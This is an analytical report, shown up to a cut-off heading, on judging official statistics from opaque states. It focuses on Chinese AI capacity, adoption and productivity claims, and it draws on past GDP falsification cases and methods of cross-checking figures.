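# Judging the Credibility of Official Figures on AI Deployment in Opaque States

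## What governments report about AI and why it is hard to check

Governments publish figures on how much computing power their country has, how many firms use AI, and what those firms have gained from it. Foreign officials and researchers use these figures to compare countries, and an international agreement on AI might one day depend on them. The figures are hardest to judge when they come from an opaque state, meaning one where outsiders cannot freely audit official data and where the press, the courts and researchers face restrictions in challenging it.

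China publishes many such figures. Its "intelligent computing capacity" reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026 (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second), according to official data in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, puts the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80 per cent, as Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported on 1 December. Labour productivity has risen by an average of 34.4 per cent at 34 factories that the government selected as national models, according to Global Times' *China unveils 34 new flagship enterprises to accelerate AI-driven transformation* (2026).

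The computing figure is a capacity claim, an official figure on AI inputs such as chips, data centres or total computing power. These inputs are physical, and making or importing the chips, housing them and powering them all leave traces that a foreign analyst can look for. A total in EFLOPS means little without the number format, because the same chip performs more 8-bit calculations per second than 16-bit ones, but officials could easily state which format they used.

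The 80 per cent figure is an adoption claim, an official figure on how many firms, people or agencies use AI. AI use leaves almost nothing to photograph, so an outsider has to check the figure by asking people. The outsider must first decide whether a firm "uses AI" when one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot, or only when a model controls something on the production line. The percentage also depends on which sectors count as "key industries", a term that could cover five sectors or fifty.

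An effect claim is an official figure on what AI changed, such as a productivity gain. Checking one requires knowing which factories used AI and for what, as with an adoption claim, and also what would have happened without AI. For example, CGTN (2025), China's state-run international broadcaster, reported that the heavy-equipment maker Sany had raised labour productivity at its Beijing factory by over 85 percent and cut the production cycle from 30 days to seven. It credited human-machine collaboration, automation, AI and the Internet of Things, among other technologies. Even with full access to its own accounts, Sany would struggle to work out how much of the productivity gain came from AI.

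A claim that is harder to check is not necessarily more likely to be false. Officials who expect nobody to catch a false claim about AI's effects have more room to invent one, but they also have less need to, because a loose enough definition will usually give them a favourable number without lying. The ordering also has exceptions, since finding a data centre hidden inside a military site is probably harder than getting the answer to a well-worded survey question.

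### Who produces the figures

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supplies the computing total and runs the smart-factory programme, while the NDRC supplies the penetration rate. The National Data Administration issues its own computing figure of 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, at the end of 2025, as reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). State research institutes also publish figures, such as the rising "innovation index" for leading manufacturers that CGTN cites from the China Center for Information Industry Development, which sits under MIIT. Much of the raw data comes from local governments and firms.

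Most of these bodies promote what they measure. The NDRC speaks for the "AI Plus" initiative, which is meant to spread AI through the economy, and also reports how far AI has spread. MIIT instructs local authorities to support smart factories and publishes the results those factories achieve. Ministries in more open states also assess their own programs, but there an audit office can demand the underlying data, opposition legislators can question the minister, newspapers can publish leaked memos, and academics can obtain firm-level records and redo the calculation. In an opaque state, these checks are absent or cannot safely contradict the government in public.

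The lack of documentation is less dramatic but probably matters more day to day. Xinhua's item on computing capacity is two sentences long and gives no number format or method. 朱 and 张 (2026), in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*, reported for the state broadcaster CCTV that an NDRC official had already given the 80 per cent figure at a press conference on 7 July. Neither that report nor Xinhua's in December explains "penetration" or lists the industries. The productivity figure passed from the factories to CCTV News to Global Times, and any notes on method that may have existed at the start were missing by the end. Outsiders make the same complaint about Chinese statistics in general. Lim (2024), in *Analysts have long complained about fuzzy statistics from China*, cites the lack of transparency about how officials compile some datasets and why they suspend others.

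Some states are more opaque than others, though, and Chinese officials and researchers do publish unflattering things. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao of the Development Research Center, a research body of China's cabinet, says AI is difficult to deploy at scale in manufacturing because of strict data and reliability requirements, differences between plants' production settings, and cost. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal told Lim that China's data reporting had improved unevenly over the 15 years he had watched it.

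### Four parts of a reported figure

When an official figure looks wrong, the temptation is to ask whether it is true or fake. A more useful approach splits it into parts:

> reported figure = true value + definitional difference + manipulation + ordinary error

The true value is the answer to the outsider's question, which may not be the question the ministry asked. The definitional difference is the gap that results from the two counting different things. Manipulation is deliberate distortion. Ordinary error is unintentional and comes from sources such as small samples, late returns, double counting and misread forms.

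In an invented example, a ministry reports that 60 per cent of firms use AI, while an outsider wants to know how many use it every week in their main line of business. The true answer is 25 per cent. The ministry also counts any firm that has bought a software package with an AI feature, which adds 28 points. Local offices eager to meet a target add 5, and sampling error happens to add 2. A foreign researcher then runs a careful survey and gets 27 per cent, which is 33 points below the ministry's figure. Manipulation accounts for only 5 of those points, but the survey can't show how much each cause contributed. The researcher might well announce, wrongly, that manipulation accounts for more than half of the ministry's figure.

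Official Chinese figures on AI can be hard to interpret without definitions. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) reports AI penetration above 80 per cent in "key industries", while *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026), from Xinhua's Korean service, reports that over 30 per cent of manufacturers above designated size (those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan) have adopted AI. Both could be correct, since "key industries" are not the same group as manufacturing firms, and a penetration rate need not be a share of firms. The same problem affects counts of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Global Times reports that an action plan from January 2026 set a goal of 1,000 "high-level" industrial AI agents by 2027. By November, according to Xinhua's *China adds 34 factories to flagship smart factory list* (2026), the newest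 flagship factories alone had developed over 1,000 industrial agents. Either the country is far ahead of its plan or "high-level" excludes most of these agents, and outsiders cannot tell which without a definition.

Any of the last three terms can be negative. Dan Wang, chief economist at Hang Seng Bank China, told Lim that local officials sometimes overstate economic performance and sometimes understate local problems. A government could also have reasons to understate its AI capacity, for instance if a treaty capped it. Wang also said that the National Bureau of Statistics habitually smooths its series so that rises and falls look gentler. To the extent that this is deliberate, it raises the figures in bad years and lowers them in good ones, so the long-run level may be about right even though the change in any single year is not.

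Differences in definition, ordinary error and manipulation call for different remedies. If a government publishes its definition, an outsider can estimate the difference it makes and subtract it. Larger samples reduce much ordinary error, and there is no reason to expect most of it to follow officials' career interests. Manipulation should be greatest where officials gain most from it, so outsiders can look for that pattern even without access to the records.

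### Figures that never appear

The decomposition applies only to published numbers, so it does not cover selective publication, where the state releases flattering figures and withholds the rest. Every published number can then be accurate while the overall picture is false. Suppose 100 factories install AI, and output rises by 30 per cent in fifty of them and does not change in the others. The average gain is 15 per cent, but a ministry that reports only on the successful fifty will announce 30 per cent, and an auditor who visits all fifty will confirm it.

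Averages for model factories carry this risk because officials choose the factories. MIIT and five other departments have selected 49 flagship factories, the top tier of a four-tier system that has more than 56,000 smart factories at the basic level. An average for the newest 34 flagships describes only those 34. The choice of indicators carries a similar risk. Xinhua's *China establishes over 30,000 smart factories* (2025) reports averages that the ministry gave in February 2025 for the tier below the flagships, covering product development time, production efficiency, defects and carbon emissions. The Global Times account of the new flagship factories gives labour productivity and production efficiency, so only production efficiency appears in both. There may be an ordinary reason for the difference, but outsiders cannot see the full list from which these indicators were chosen.

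Sometimes the omission is visible. China's unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3 per cent in June 2023, Lim recounts, and in August Beijing stopped releasing it, citing a need for "further optimization". When the series returned in December the rate was 14.9 per cent, and the statistics bureau explained that it now left out students, which it said gave a more accurate picture. So the episode contains a gap in publication followed by a change of definition. Whether the new definition also counts as manipulation depends on why officials chose it, which outsiders cannot observe. But the bureau did announce the change, so users at least know not to compare the two rates directly. (Some of the 6.4-point fall may also be real, since the two figures are six months apart.)

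People noticed when the youth series disappeared because they expected it every month. Most series can disappear with less notice. Saillofest (2026), in *La Chine publie 7 fois moins de séries statistiques*, puts the number of statistical series China publishes at a seventh of what it was ten years earlier. The exact ratio depends on how one counts, since a price index with thirty regional breakdowns could be one series or thirty-one. Missing AI figures are even harder to notice, because many AI figures are new and published irregularly, with no set release date.

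### How much a suspicious result should count

Most checks on official figures end in something short of proof: a growth rate that looks too smooth, or a survey that comes out well below the ministry's number. The standard rule for how far such a result should shift a belief is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest when written in odds:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely one thought manipulation was before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are how likely one should think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing that result if officials manipulated the figure, divided by the chance of seeing it if they did not, which people tend to forget to consider.

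In a hypothetical case, an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that officials manipulated an AI adoption figure, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The analyst then finds that the figure is far higher than an independent survey's estimate. Manipulated figures would show such a gap 90 per cent of the time, but honest figures would show it 60 per cent of the time because AI adoption is so loosely defined. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 0.375, so the gap raises the probability of manipulation only from 20 to about 27 per cent.

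Out of 100 figures like this one, officials manipulated 20 and compiled 80 honestly. The gap appears in 18 of the manipulated figures and 48 of the honest ones, so an analyst who infers manipulation from every gap is wrong 48 times out of 66.

Now suppose both sides use one published definition, so that honest figures show a large gap only 5 per cent of the time. The ratio becomes 18, and the same finding raises the analyst's estimate from 20 per cent to about 82 per cent. Officials behaved the same way in both cases, and the only change is how often honest figures show a large gap. It is therefore often more useful to find out what a figure counts than to collect another suspicious comparison.

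Passing a test is also evidence. With the loose definition, 2 manipulated figures and 32 honest ones show no gap, so a figure that matches the survey lowers the probability of manipulation from 20 per cent to about 6. In this example, a match changes the estimate more than a gap does. A match is evidence only while officials are not tailoring figures to pass the test. If they learn which survey the analyst uses and adjust their invented figures until these show a gap no more often than honest ones, the ratio is 1 and the test provides no evidence.

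Several suspicious results can strengthen each other if they would not all go wrong for the same reason. Three unrelated checks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 3.4, which would raise the analyst's probability from 20 per cent to 46. Three surveys that use the same narrow definition of AI are closer to a single check, because the definition could skew all three in the same way.

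The same arithmetic applies to selective publication. If a government releases only good news, it is about as likely to publish a flattering figure when AI is working in a few dozen showcase plants as when it is transforming the whole economy, so the figure should barely change anyone's estimate of how widely AI is used. Yang's remarks on the obstacles to AI in manufacturing deserve more weight, because a government that filters for good news would seldom allow them to be published unless they were at least partly true.

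## When officials misreport: incentives and admitted cases

An analyst estimating the prior odds of manipulation can start with what officials stand to gain. Misreporting is most likely where a superior sets a numerical target, a subordinate's promotion or funding depends on meeting it, the same subordinate supplies the number, and nobody independent checks it. Chinese local GDP has met all four conditions. In *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, Nian (2023) considers the problem particularly severe in China because the state relies heavily on GDP growth to evaluate local leaders and lacks other sources of information, such as media exposure and protests.

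In simple terms, inflating a figure pays an official when

> benefit of the better figure > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

In the early 2010s officials had much to gain from misreporting. Chen, who studied growth targets in Chinese cities, estimates that a better result relative to the target raises an official's probability of promotion by 9 to 10 per cent. Ye Qing, deputy director of Hubei province's statistics bureau, said in *What's Behind China's Mass Fabrication of Official Figures?* (2017), published by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, that the direct beneficiaries were mayors hoping to become party chiefs and deputy mayors hoping to become mayors. The penalties were light. Under Communist Party rules the worst an individual faced was expulsion from the party, and less serious cases brought a warning. The inequality also leaves out the risk of refusing to cheat. Caixin's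 editorial *Officials Who Cook the Books Must Be Held Responsible* (2018) mentions reports of statistics officials who lost their posts for refusing to forge data.

Economic slowdowns made the pressure worse. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Taming Cycles*, show that local governments raised their growth targets quickly in booms and lowered them only slowly afterwards, which left officials with a gap between target and actual growth, particularly after 2010. They could close it by borrowing and building, without falsifying anything. *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a brief on the same study from Stanford's SCCEI, puts the resulting local government debt at 14 per cent of China's GDP. A road that nobody needs still counts towards GDP, so an official can meet a growth target with an accurate figure from which outsiders learn very little.

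Officials often needed firms' cooperation to falsify figures outright. The National Bureau of Statistics had tried to bypass local governments by having a million large companies report directly to Beijing through an online platform, and local officials responded by getting companies to misreport. Caixin describes one arrangement in which a local government encouraged a firm to write fake invoices, taxed the nonexistent income, and returned the money as subsidies. In Hengshan county in Hunan, 39 companies reported output of 4.4 billion yuan when the real figure was 580 million. Some officials threatened firms, according to a People's Daily social media article cited in the South China Morning Post's *Why Chinese officials are suddenly coming clean over cooking the books*. Data reported directly by firms are therefore not independent of a local government that can reward or punish those firms.

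### The admitted Chinese cases

Outsiders rarely learn the true value behind an inflated figure, but between January 2017 and January 2018 several Chinese local governments disclosed some of this information themselves.

On 17 January 2017 Chen Qiufa, governor of Liaoning province, told the provincial legislature that cities and counties had falsified fiscal revenue and other data from 2011 to 2014. Reported fiscal revenue was about 20 per cent too high overall and more than double the real amount in some counties, according to Caixin's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017). The central government already knew most of this, since its inspectors had complained of an "epidemic" of false data in Liaoning in 2014 and the National Audit Office had described the problem in 2016. Chen became governor in 2015, after the period covered by the false figures.

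It is less clear how much Liaoning inflated its GDP. The South China Morning Post applies the 20 per cent to GDP, whereas Caixin, citing the official People's Daily, applies it to fiscal revenue. If Liaoning invented a fifth of its fiscal revenue, it probably inflated its GDP too, but not necessarily by a fifth.

According to Caixin's *Officials Come Clean About Cooking the Books* (2018), the audit office found that Liaoning inflated its figures by more each year. Growth targets tend to produce this pattern because each year's growth is measured from the previous year's reported level. Suppose an economy is stuck at 100 and its officials must report growth of 8 per cent a year. They report 108, then 117, then 126. After three years the reported level is 26 per cent too high, and an honest report in the fourth year would show a fall of 21 per cent. Liaoning's governor partly blamed the earlier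 false figures for the province's failure to meet its 2016 targets. The province's official GDP shrank by 2.2 per cent in the first nine months of that year, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of that fall was real.

In January 2018 the government of Inner Mongolia, a northern region, said it had overstated its 2016 industrial output by 290 billion yuan, or 40 per cent of the total. If that means the reported total, the region had published a figure of about 725 billion yuan and the corrected one is about 435 billion. The region also revised its 2016 fiscal revenue down by 26 per cent. Its largest city, Baotou, had claimed fiscal revenue of 27.1 billion yuan for that year, but Caixin calculated from the mayor's report that the real amount was about 13 billion. The regional government had by then halted a 30.5 billion yuan subway project in the city, the South China Morning Post reported.

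The Binhai New Area, an economic zone in the port city of Tianjin, is harder to classify. In the same month it cut its 2016 GDP by 33.4 per cent, from about 1 trillion yuan to 665.4 billion. Officials said they had "wrung out" false data and had stopped counting the entire activity of companies that registered in Binhai but did business elsewhere. They did not publish how much of the cut came from each change, so the size of the manipulation is still unknown. The second reason does not fully excuse the old figure, because the national statistics bureau had long required local governments to count only activity within their borders. The radio network that announced the new figure deleted its post within hours, though People's Daily and other official media confirmed the figure.

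Nobody outside government has verified the corrected figures, and local governments by then had reasons to report low ones. Because Liaoning had inflated its revenue, Beijing had sent the province smaller payments and collected more tax from it. An unnamed city party chief put the cost in his area at 1,000 yuan per taxpayer per year, and told People's Daily that "bragging is taxable as well". By 2018 the central government was also giving GDP growth less weight when judging officials, and slower growth had left many local budgets short. Weak revenue figures help a local government that is asking Beijing for money, so some of the corrections may have gone too far. The admissions show that large falsification can last for years, but they came mostly from places that central inspectors and auditors had already examined, so they can't show how common it is elsewhere.

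### Looking for falsification without a confession

Where nobody has confessed, researchers have searched the figures for distortions that follow officials' interests.

Jeremy Wallace, a political scientist at Cornell University, used the timing of promotions to look for inflated growth figures. He took each province's reported GDP growth from 2000 to 2009 and subtracted the growth of its electricity consumption, which superiors watch less closely. The difference was about one percentage point larger in years when a province changed its governor or party secretary. Quarterly data for 2001 to 2008, which used electricity production, gave an effect of slightly over 1 to slightly over 1.5 points. An increase of that size could lift a province from a middling 10 per cent to the top of the growth rankings. Leaders may also stimulate the real economy around a change of leadership, for instance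 by spending on services, which use little electricity. The effect survived when Wallace controlled for industrial growth, the size of the service sector and growth in construction, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, borrowed a test that accounting researchers use to catch companies that nudge their earnings past a threshold. For 2002 to 2015, they subtracted each local government's growth target from its reported growth. Among prefectures, the level of government below provinces, 171 results were on or just above the target and only 36 were just below it. Among provinces, the numbers were 39 and 11. Better policy or harder work would raise all the results, but would not leave so few just below the target. If the two prefecture groups would otherwise have been about equal,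 roughly 67 of the 207 results were moved from just below the target to on or just above it. The test reveals little about how much growth was overstated, because a result just above the target may have needed only a small increase to get there.

The extra growth that lifts a place to its target might also be real. Lyu and colleagues split each growth rate into the part that electricity use, freight and bank loans would predict and an unexplained remainder, which they treat as growth on paper. They found a sharp break at the target in the remainder and a weaker one in the predicted part. Chen also finds growth rates clustering above the target, at 1.5 to 2 times the expected frequency, but thinks much of the growth was real. Firms' energy use and pollution emissions suggest that much of the jump in their reported output came from actual activity, for example factories producing more when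 their city was close to its target. Any real activity that electricity, freight and loans fail to capture ends up in Lyu and colleagues' remainder, so the invented share is probably smaller than their split implies. The pressure to meet targets also changes over time. In 2025, 16 of China's 31 provinces reported missing their GDP targets.

Chinese officials appear to have manipulated even workplace death counts, which should be harder to fudge than GDP. In 2004 China gave each province a yearly "death ceiling" for workplace accidents, and exceeding it could cost the responsible official a promotion. Reported deaths fell by about 45 per cent between 2005 and 2012, roughly what the ceilings required. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that provinces' reported deaths bunched at or just below their ceilings. In the American Economic Association interview *Staying beneath the death ceiling*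 (2017), Fisman describes a leader with a ceiling of 1,300 making sure to get 1,300 "but not 1,301". The data showed no such pattern as late as the third quarter, so the adjustment came at the end of the year. A province could achieve that honestly by closing its most dangerous mines in December, but Fisman and Wang think manipulation highly likely. Fisman claims only that officials found some way to fudge the numbers, not that deaths went unreported. He compares them with Chicago police officers who, according to press exposés, reclassified homicides as natural deaths.

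Incentives to misreport also distort official figures outside China. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) compared African governments' administrative records with household surveys. It used 46 surveys from 21 countries, according to the Center for Global Development's summary, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. School enrolment grew by 3.1 percentage points more in the official records than in the surveys, a bias that did not appear outside Africa. Money seems to explain much of the gap. It was 2.4 points before countries abolished school fees, and it grew by about 10 points once governments instead paid schools a grant per pupil, because schools could then get more money by exaggerating their enrolment.

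Sandefur and Glassman found a similar effect in vaccination. From 2000, GAVI, an international vaccine fund, paid eligible countries a fixed sum for each additional child they reported vaccinating against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Sandefur and Glassman estimate that the payments led 41 African countries to overstate coverage by 5 per cent. IHME, a health research institute in Seattle, had found a larger discrepancy. Governments receiving the payments reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children, while surveys showed 7.4 million. GAVI had paid $290 million, but should have paid $150 million based on the survey figures.

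The vaccination evidence is weaker than it first looks. A later comparison of official coverage with 71 surveys found that governments overstated coverage of every vaccine it examined, by a median of 26 to 30 per cent, and overstated coverage of the vaccine GAVI had paid for no more than the others. This suggests that most of the overstatement had other causes, such as poor record-keeping. The payments may still have contributed, since a clinic that invents a child's visit may well record several vaccines for it. The school evidence is stronger because the gap widened after the funding changed.

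Sandefur and Glassman also report that governments misled donors about vaccination, but in education the schools misled their own governments. An outsider who finds a false national figure should therefore not assume that the national government knows it is false.

### AI targets, quotas and rankings

In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, called for the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It did not define the rate or say how to measure it. Geopolitechs' commentary, *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, takes the 2027 goal to mean over 70 per cent of people in China. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, takes the 2030 goal to mean deployment across 90 per cent of large parts of the economy. Geopolitechs' own translation also extends the rate to "other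 applications", which could cover nearly any AI product.

Provinces are setting their own quotas. *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for “Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing”* (2026), from the provincial government, sets a target for 2027 of about 100 high-level industrial agents, a tenth of the national goal of 1,000. It also calls for an AI "diagnostic" at every industrial enterprise above designated size and at least 100 model cases of AI use. At least 10,000 factories are to assess their own use of AI. About 5,000 of the more advanced ones should apply it in over 20 per cent of "scenarios", and about 100 of the best in over 50 per cent.

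Whoever counts AI use under these quotas has a lot of discretion. Instruments can contradict reported pollution figures, but no meter records AI use. A factory can raise its coverage by counting its old scheduling software as AI, or by merging several scenarios that don't use AI into one. Fisman argues from the death ceilings that if officials game a measure as objective as deaths, we should worry more about measures that are easier to manipulate. If Jiangsu ever publishes coverage for each factory, outsiders can check whether results cluster just above the 20 and 50 per cent thresholds, as growth rates did just above their targets.

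Rankings give officials a reason to inflate figures in a way the bunching test cannot detect. Ma and Wang (2026) report for Xinhua, in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, that a national research centre placed Anhui province fifth for AI use in key manufacturing scenarios and seventh for the share of larger manufacturers using large AI models. An official with a target has no need to exaggerate once the province reaches it, but in a ranking every extra point might help. Inflation would therefore be spread across all the figures and leave no gap just below a threshold.

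The evidence that careers depend on these numbers is much weaker than for GDP, where researchers have measured the effect on promotion. Neither the State Council's document nor Jiangsu's announcement ties a promotion or a payment to meeting the targets. Singer describes the policy as a demand signal from the central government that local governments and private capital then act on, and notes that local governments competed fiercely to become AI hubs in the 2010s. It is therefore plausible that a mayor gains from good AI figures. On the incentives alone, a provincial AI adoption figure deserves more suspicion of manipulation than a statistic nobody competes over, but less than provincial GDP deserved in 2012.

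That prior should rise if the targets prove hard to reach. Singer predicted in September 2025 that China would miss the 90 per cent goal because investors had pulled back from AI start-ups, whose funding had fallen to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of that year, the lowest in a decade. If Singer is right, local officials will face the kind of gap between target and reality that Chang and colleagues describe for growth. If AI spreads faster than the targets require, officials will have little reason to misreport. They may also respond to the targets as they did with roads, by encouraging firms to install AI that does little for them, which would make the adoption figure accurate but nearly useless as a guide to AI's effect on the economy.

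### Whether the central government wants accurate figures

Beijing has its own reasons to punish false data. After Liaoning's admission, the finance ministry said the falsification had distorted the central authorities' judgement of the economy and called it a "severe breach of national law", according to Caixin's *Finance Ministry Calls Liaoning Data Inflation ‘Severe Breach of National Law’* (2017). Central inspectors and auditors did much to expose the cases. In June 2017 a party body led by President Xi Jinping approved a guideline on punishing those responsible, and the statistics bureau announced that it would organise the compilation of provincial GDP itself from 2019. An amendment to the Statistics Law, meant to combat fraud and increase legal accountability, went to the legislature in April 2024. Bernard Aw, an economist at the credit insurer Coface, told Lim that the more serious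 criticism of Chinese data concerns falsification by local governments, and that the amendment was a sign Beijing was trying to deal with it.

This is a good reason not to treat every Chinese figure as propaganda. National officials who plan budgets around false numbers make expensive mistakes, and taking the calculation away from the officials judged by it removes one of the conditions for misreporting. Enforcement has been much weaker. Caixin complained in its 2018 editorial that the punishments in Liaoning had so far been only warnings or fines, although the law allows criminal liability. When investigators found that a district government in Shanxi province had made up 5.04 billion yuan of investment projects, the officials involved received penalties ranging from warnings to demotion.

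The argument also applies only partly to AI. False revenue eventually cost Liaoning money, because Beijing taxed the province on it. A province that overstates its AI adoption owes no extra tax and may attract investors, so it has no comparable reason to admit it. The central ministries that promote AI also benefit from inflated figures.

National leaders may also be able to learn the truth without correcting the figures they publish. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party chief of Liaoning and later premier, said he judged its economy by electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank lending rather than the local statisticians' figures. *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems* (Jiang and Wallace, 2017) argues that authoritarian governments draw on informal channels as well as formal reports, and finds that the two can substitute for each other. A minister with a trusted contact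 in a province therefore needs accurate public statistics less than foreign readers, who have only those statistics.

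## Comparing official economic figures with one another

Officials who inflate one figure usually have to inflate related ones too. A province that claims 10 per cent more steel than it made should also report more electricity use, ore deliveries, wages and tax payments, which different offices record. An outsider can therefore test a figure without knowing the true value by checking it against related figures. A mismatch shows that at least one figure is wrong or that the two measure different things, but it doesn't show which one to believe.

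The method works best on a figure that can be checked against many related ones. GDP has dozens, partly because statisticians calculate it both from what the economy produces and from what households, firms, governments and foreigners spend. A national AI adoption rate has hardly any. Most of what researchers know about these tests therefore comes from GDP, especially China's.

### Provinces that add up to more than the country

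The simplest check is to compare the provinces' combined GDP with the national figure. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) does this for 1992 to 2017. In the mid-1990s the provincial total was 4 to 6 per cent below the national figure. After 2003 it was higher, and from 2006 the excess settled at about 5 per cent. The two totals can differ because the National Bureau of Statistics makes its own estimate instead of adding up what the provinces report. It uses the same surveys as the provinces, plus economic censuses and records such as land sales, vehicle registrations and customs data.

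On the production side, the entire excess of the provinces' combined GDP over the national figure was in industry. On the spending side, it was mainly in investment, where the provincial total exceeded the national figure by about 13 per cent of GDP in 2016. This made the provinces' reported spending much larger than their reported output. Local statisticians have no data on trade with other provinces, so they enter whatever net export figure makes the two sides balance. Together the provinces reported net exports about 8 per cent of GDP below the national figure, which brought the excess in spending down to 5 per cent. Trade between provinces should have cancelled out in the total, since one province's purchase is another's sale, but it did not.

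Some of the excess may be double counting, as when the Binhai New Area counted business that companies registered there did elsewhere. A more serious objection is that the gap exists because the bureau corrected the provinces' figures, so the national figure could still be right. The bureau knew that the raw data were too high. In 2007, the value added that larger industrial firms reported in an annual survey exceeded China's total official industrial GDP, which also includes small firms, so the bureau must have adjusted the survey figures down.

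Comparing the sum of provincial GDP with the national total is probably no longer a useful check. Since the national statistics bureau took over compiling provincial GDP, the two should match by design, so an outsider learns little from a match.

### Tax revenue and industrial output

To check whether the bureau had lowered the provincial figures enough, Chen and colleagues used value-added tax (VAT), which local officials had little reason to inflate. China charged VAT on almost all industrial firms at a standard rate of 17 per cent until 2018. Before 2016 three quarters of the revenue went to the central government, so a local government that reported VAT it had not collected would still have owed Beijing its share. A national computer network also compares the tax that sellers and buyers record on each transaction, which makes evasion harder.

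The method assumes that VAT revenue from industry is proportional to true industrial output, so the two should grow at the same rate unless enforcement or tax rules change. From 2009 to 2016 VAT revenue from industry grew by about 5.3 per cent a year, 3.4 points more slowly than official industrial GDP. Industry makes up about a third of the economy, so replacing its official growth with the growth of its tax revenue lowers estimated GDP growth by about 1.1 points a year. Doing the same for wholesale and retail trade raises the reduction to 1.5 points, and a related correction to construction raises it to about 1.8. Official GDP growth before adjusting for inflation averaged 11.5 per cent a year from 2010 to 2016, and the re-estimate is 9.65 per cent.

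The provincial admissions of 2017 and 2018 offer a rough test of the method. By its estimates, Liaoning had overstated its 2015 GDP by about 9 per cent and Inner Mongolia by about 15, while Guangdong and Zhejiang had not overstated growth. When Liaoning and Inner Mongolia revised their own figures, the new ones were about 22 and 11 per cent below the previous year's. The method identified the right provinces but estimated the size of the overstatement badly, although the revisions may have been too large.

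David Dollar, an economist at the Brookings Institution, made the strongest argument against the 1.8-point estimate in a comment published with the paper. China exempted some exports from VAT, withdrew many of the exemptions in the mid-2000s and restored them when the financial crisis hit in 2008. Exports could then grow for several years without adding to tax revenue. Chen and colleagues had allowed for rebates, where the state collects the tax and pays it back, but exemptions don't appear in the tax data because no tax is collected. The gap between tax revenue and output was widest from 2009 to 2011, just after the exemptions returned.

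Dollar could check this against another estimate in the same paper. Chen and colleagues measured how provinces' industrial output moved with electricity use, rail cargo, trade, tax revenue and night-time light before 2008, then used that relationship to predict output in later years. A version without the light and tax data gives an overstatement of only 0.6 points a year. For 2010 and 2011, it implies that official growth was 0.4 points too low, while the tax method implies it was 3.3 points too high. For 2012 to 2016, the two nearly agree, at 1.0 and 1.3 points. Dollar concluded that the robust finding was an overstatement of about one point a year. This seems right, because the later estimates agree even though tax exemptions can distort only one of them.

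Other errors could push the estimate either way. Wei Xiong, who co-wrote the study of growth targets described earlier, noted that the places that confessed had inflated tax revenue as well as GDP. If they inflated VAT, the re-estimate is too high. Eswar Prasad, an economist who has worked on China, suspected it was too low, because services were growing quickly and are hard to tax. A few years earlier, statisticians had revised their sample of service firms, which added a few percentage points to GDP. Chang-Tai Hsieh, who co-wrote the paper, said the official numbers were not that far from the truth, and that Singapore's national accounts also contained inconsistencies.

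### Electricity, freight and foreign customs records

In 2007, Li Keqiang, then a senior official, told an ambassador that China's GDP figures were "man-made" and that he preferred to look at electricity, rail cargo and bank loans. His remarks became famous in 2010, according to the American Economic Association. The Economist combined the three measures into a "Keqiang index", a weighted average of their growth rates. When the index is much lower than GDP growth, analysts suspect that GDP is inflated.

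The index can also grow more slowly than GDP when nobody has falsified the GDP figure. Suppose industry and services each produce 50 of an economy's 100 units of output, and industry uses four units of electricity per unit of output while services use one. Electricity use is 250 units. If industry grows by 2 per cent and services by 8, output rises by 5 per cent, to 105, but electricity use rises by only about 3 per cent, to 258. China's economy changed in roughly this way, with services rising from about 43 per cent of GDP in 2007 to 52 per cent in 2017. Chen and colleagues therefore preferred to use their indicators to predict industrial output only. They also dropped bank loans, because much of the new lending after the 2008 stimulus went into infrastructure.

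Another weakness of the index is that Chinese agencies also compile the electricity, freight and loan figures. In *Is China Fudging its Figures?* (2015), Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used a benchmark that Chinese officials do not control, the exports to China that other countries recorded from 2000 to 2014. China buys more from abroad when its economy speeds up, so they looked for the Chinese indicators that moved most closely with those exports. They combined indicators using the first principal component, a single series that captures as much as possible of the movement several series share. The best combination contained electricity, rail freight, raw materials and retail sales, and such combinations were much more informative than GDP alone.

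They also found that GDP itself became markedly more informative after 2008, the same period in which Chen and colleagues found that overstatement got worse. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns fluctuations in growth and the second concerns its level. If true growth is 5, 3 and 6 per cent in successive years and officials report 7, 5 and 8, the reported figure is always two points too high but rises and falls exactly as the true one does. The tax method would detect this overstatement, but a comparison of fluctuations would not. The team's later paper, *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2019), combined eight indicators other than GDP into a China Cyclical Activity Tracker and concluded that Chinese statistics had broadly become more reliable, again with respect to fluctuations. The tracker has since diverged from the official data at times, and *Official GDP vs. Alternatives*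 (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, interprets the divergence as a sign that officials overstated growth in 2022.

Imports are also an imperfect benchmark. They fall when the yuan weakens or when Chinese factories start making parts they used to buy abroad, even if the economy has not slowed.

### Growth that hardly varies

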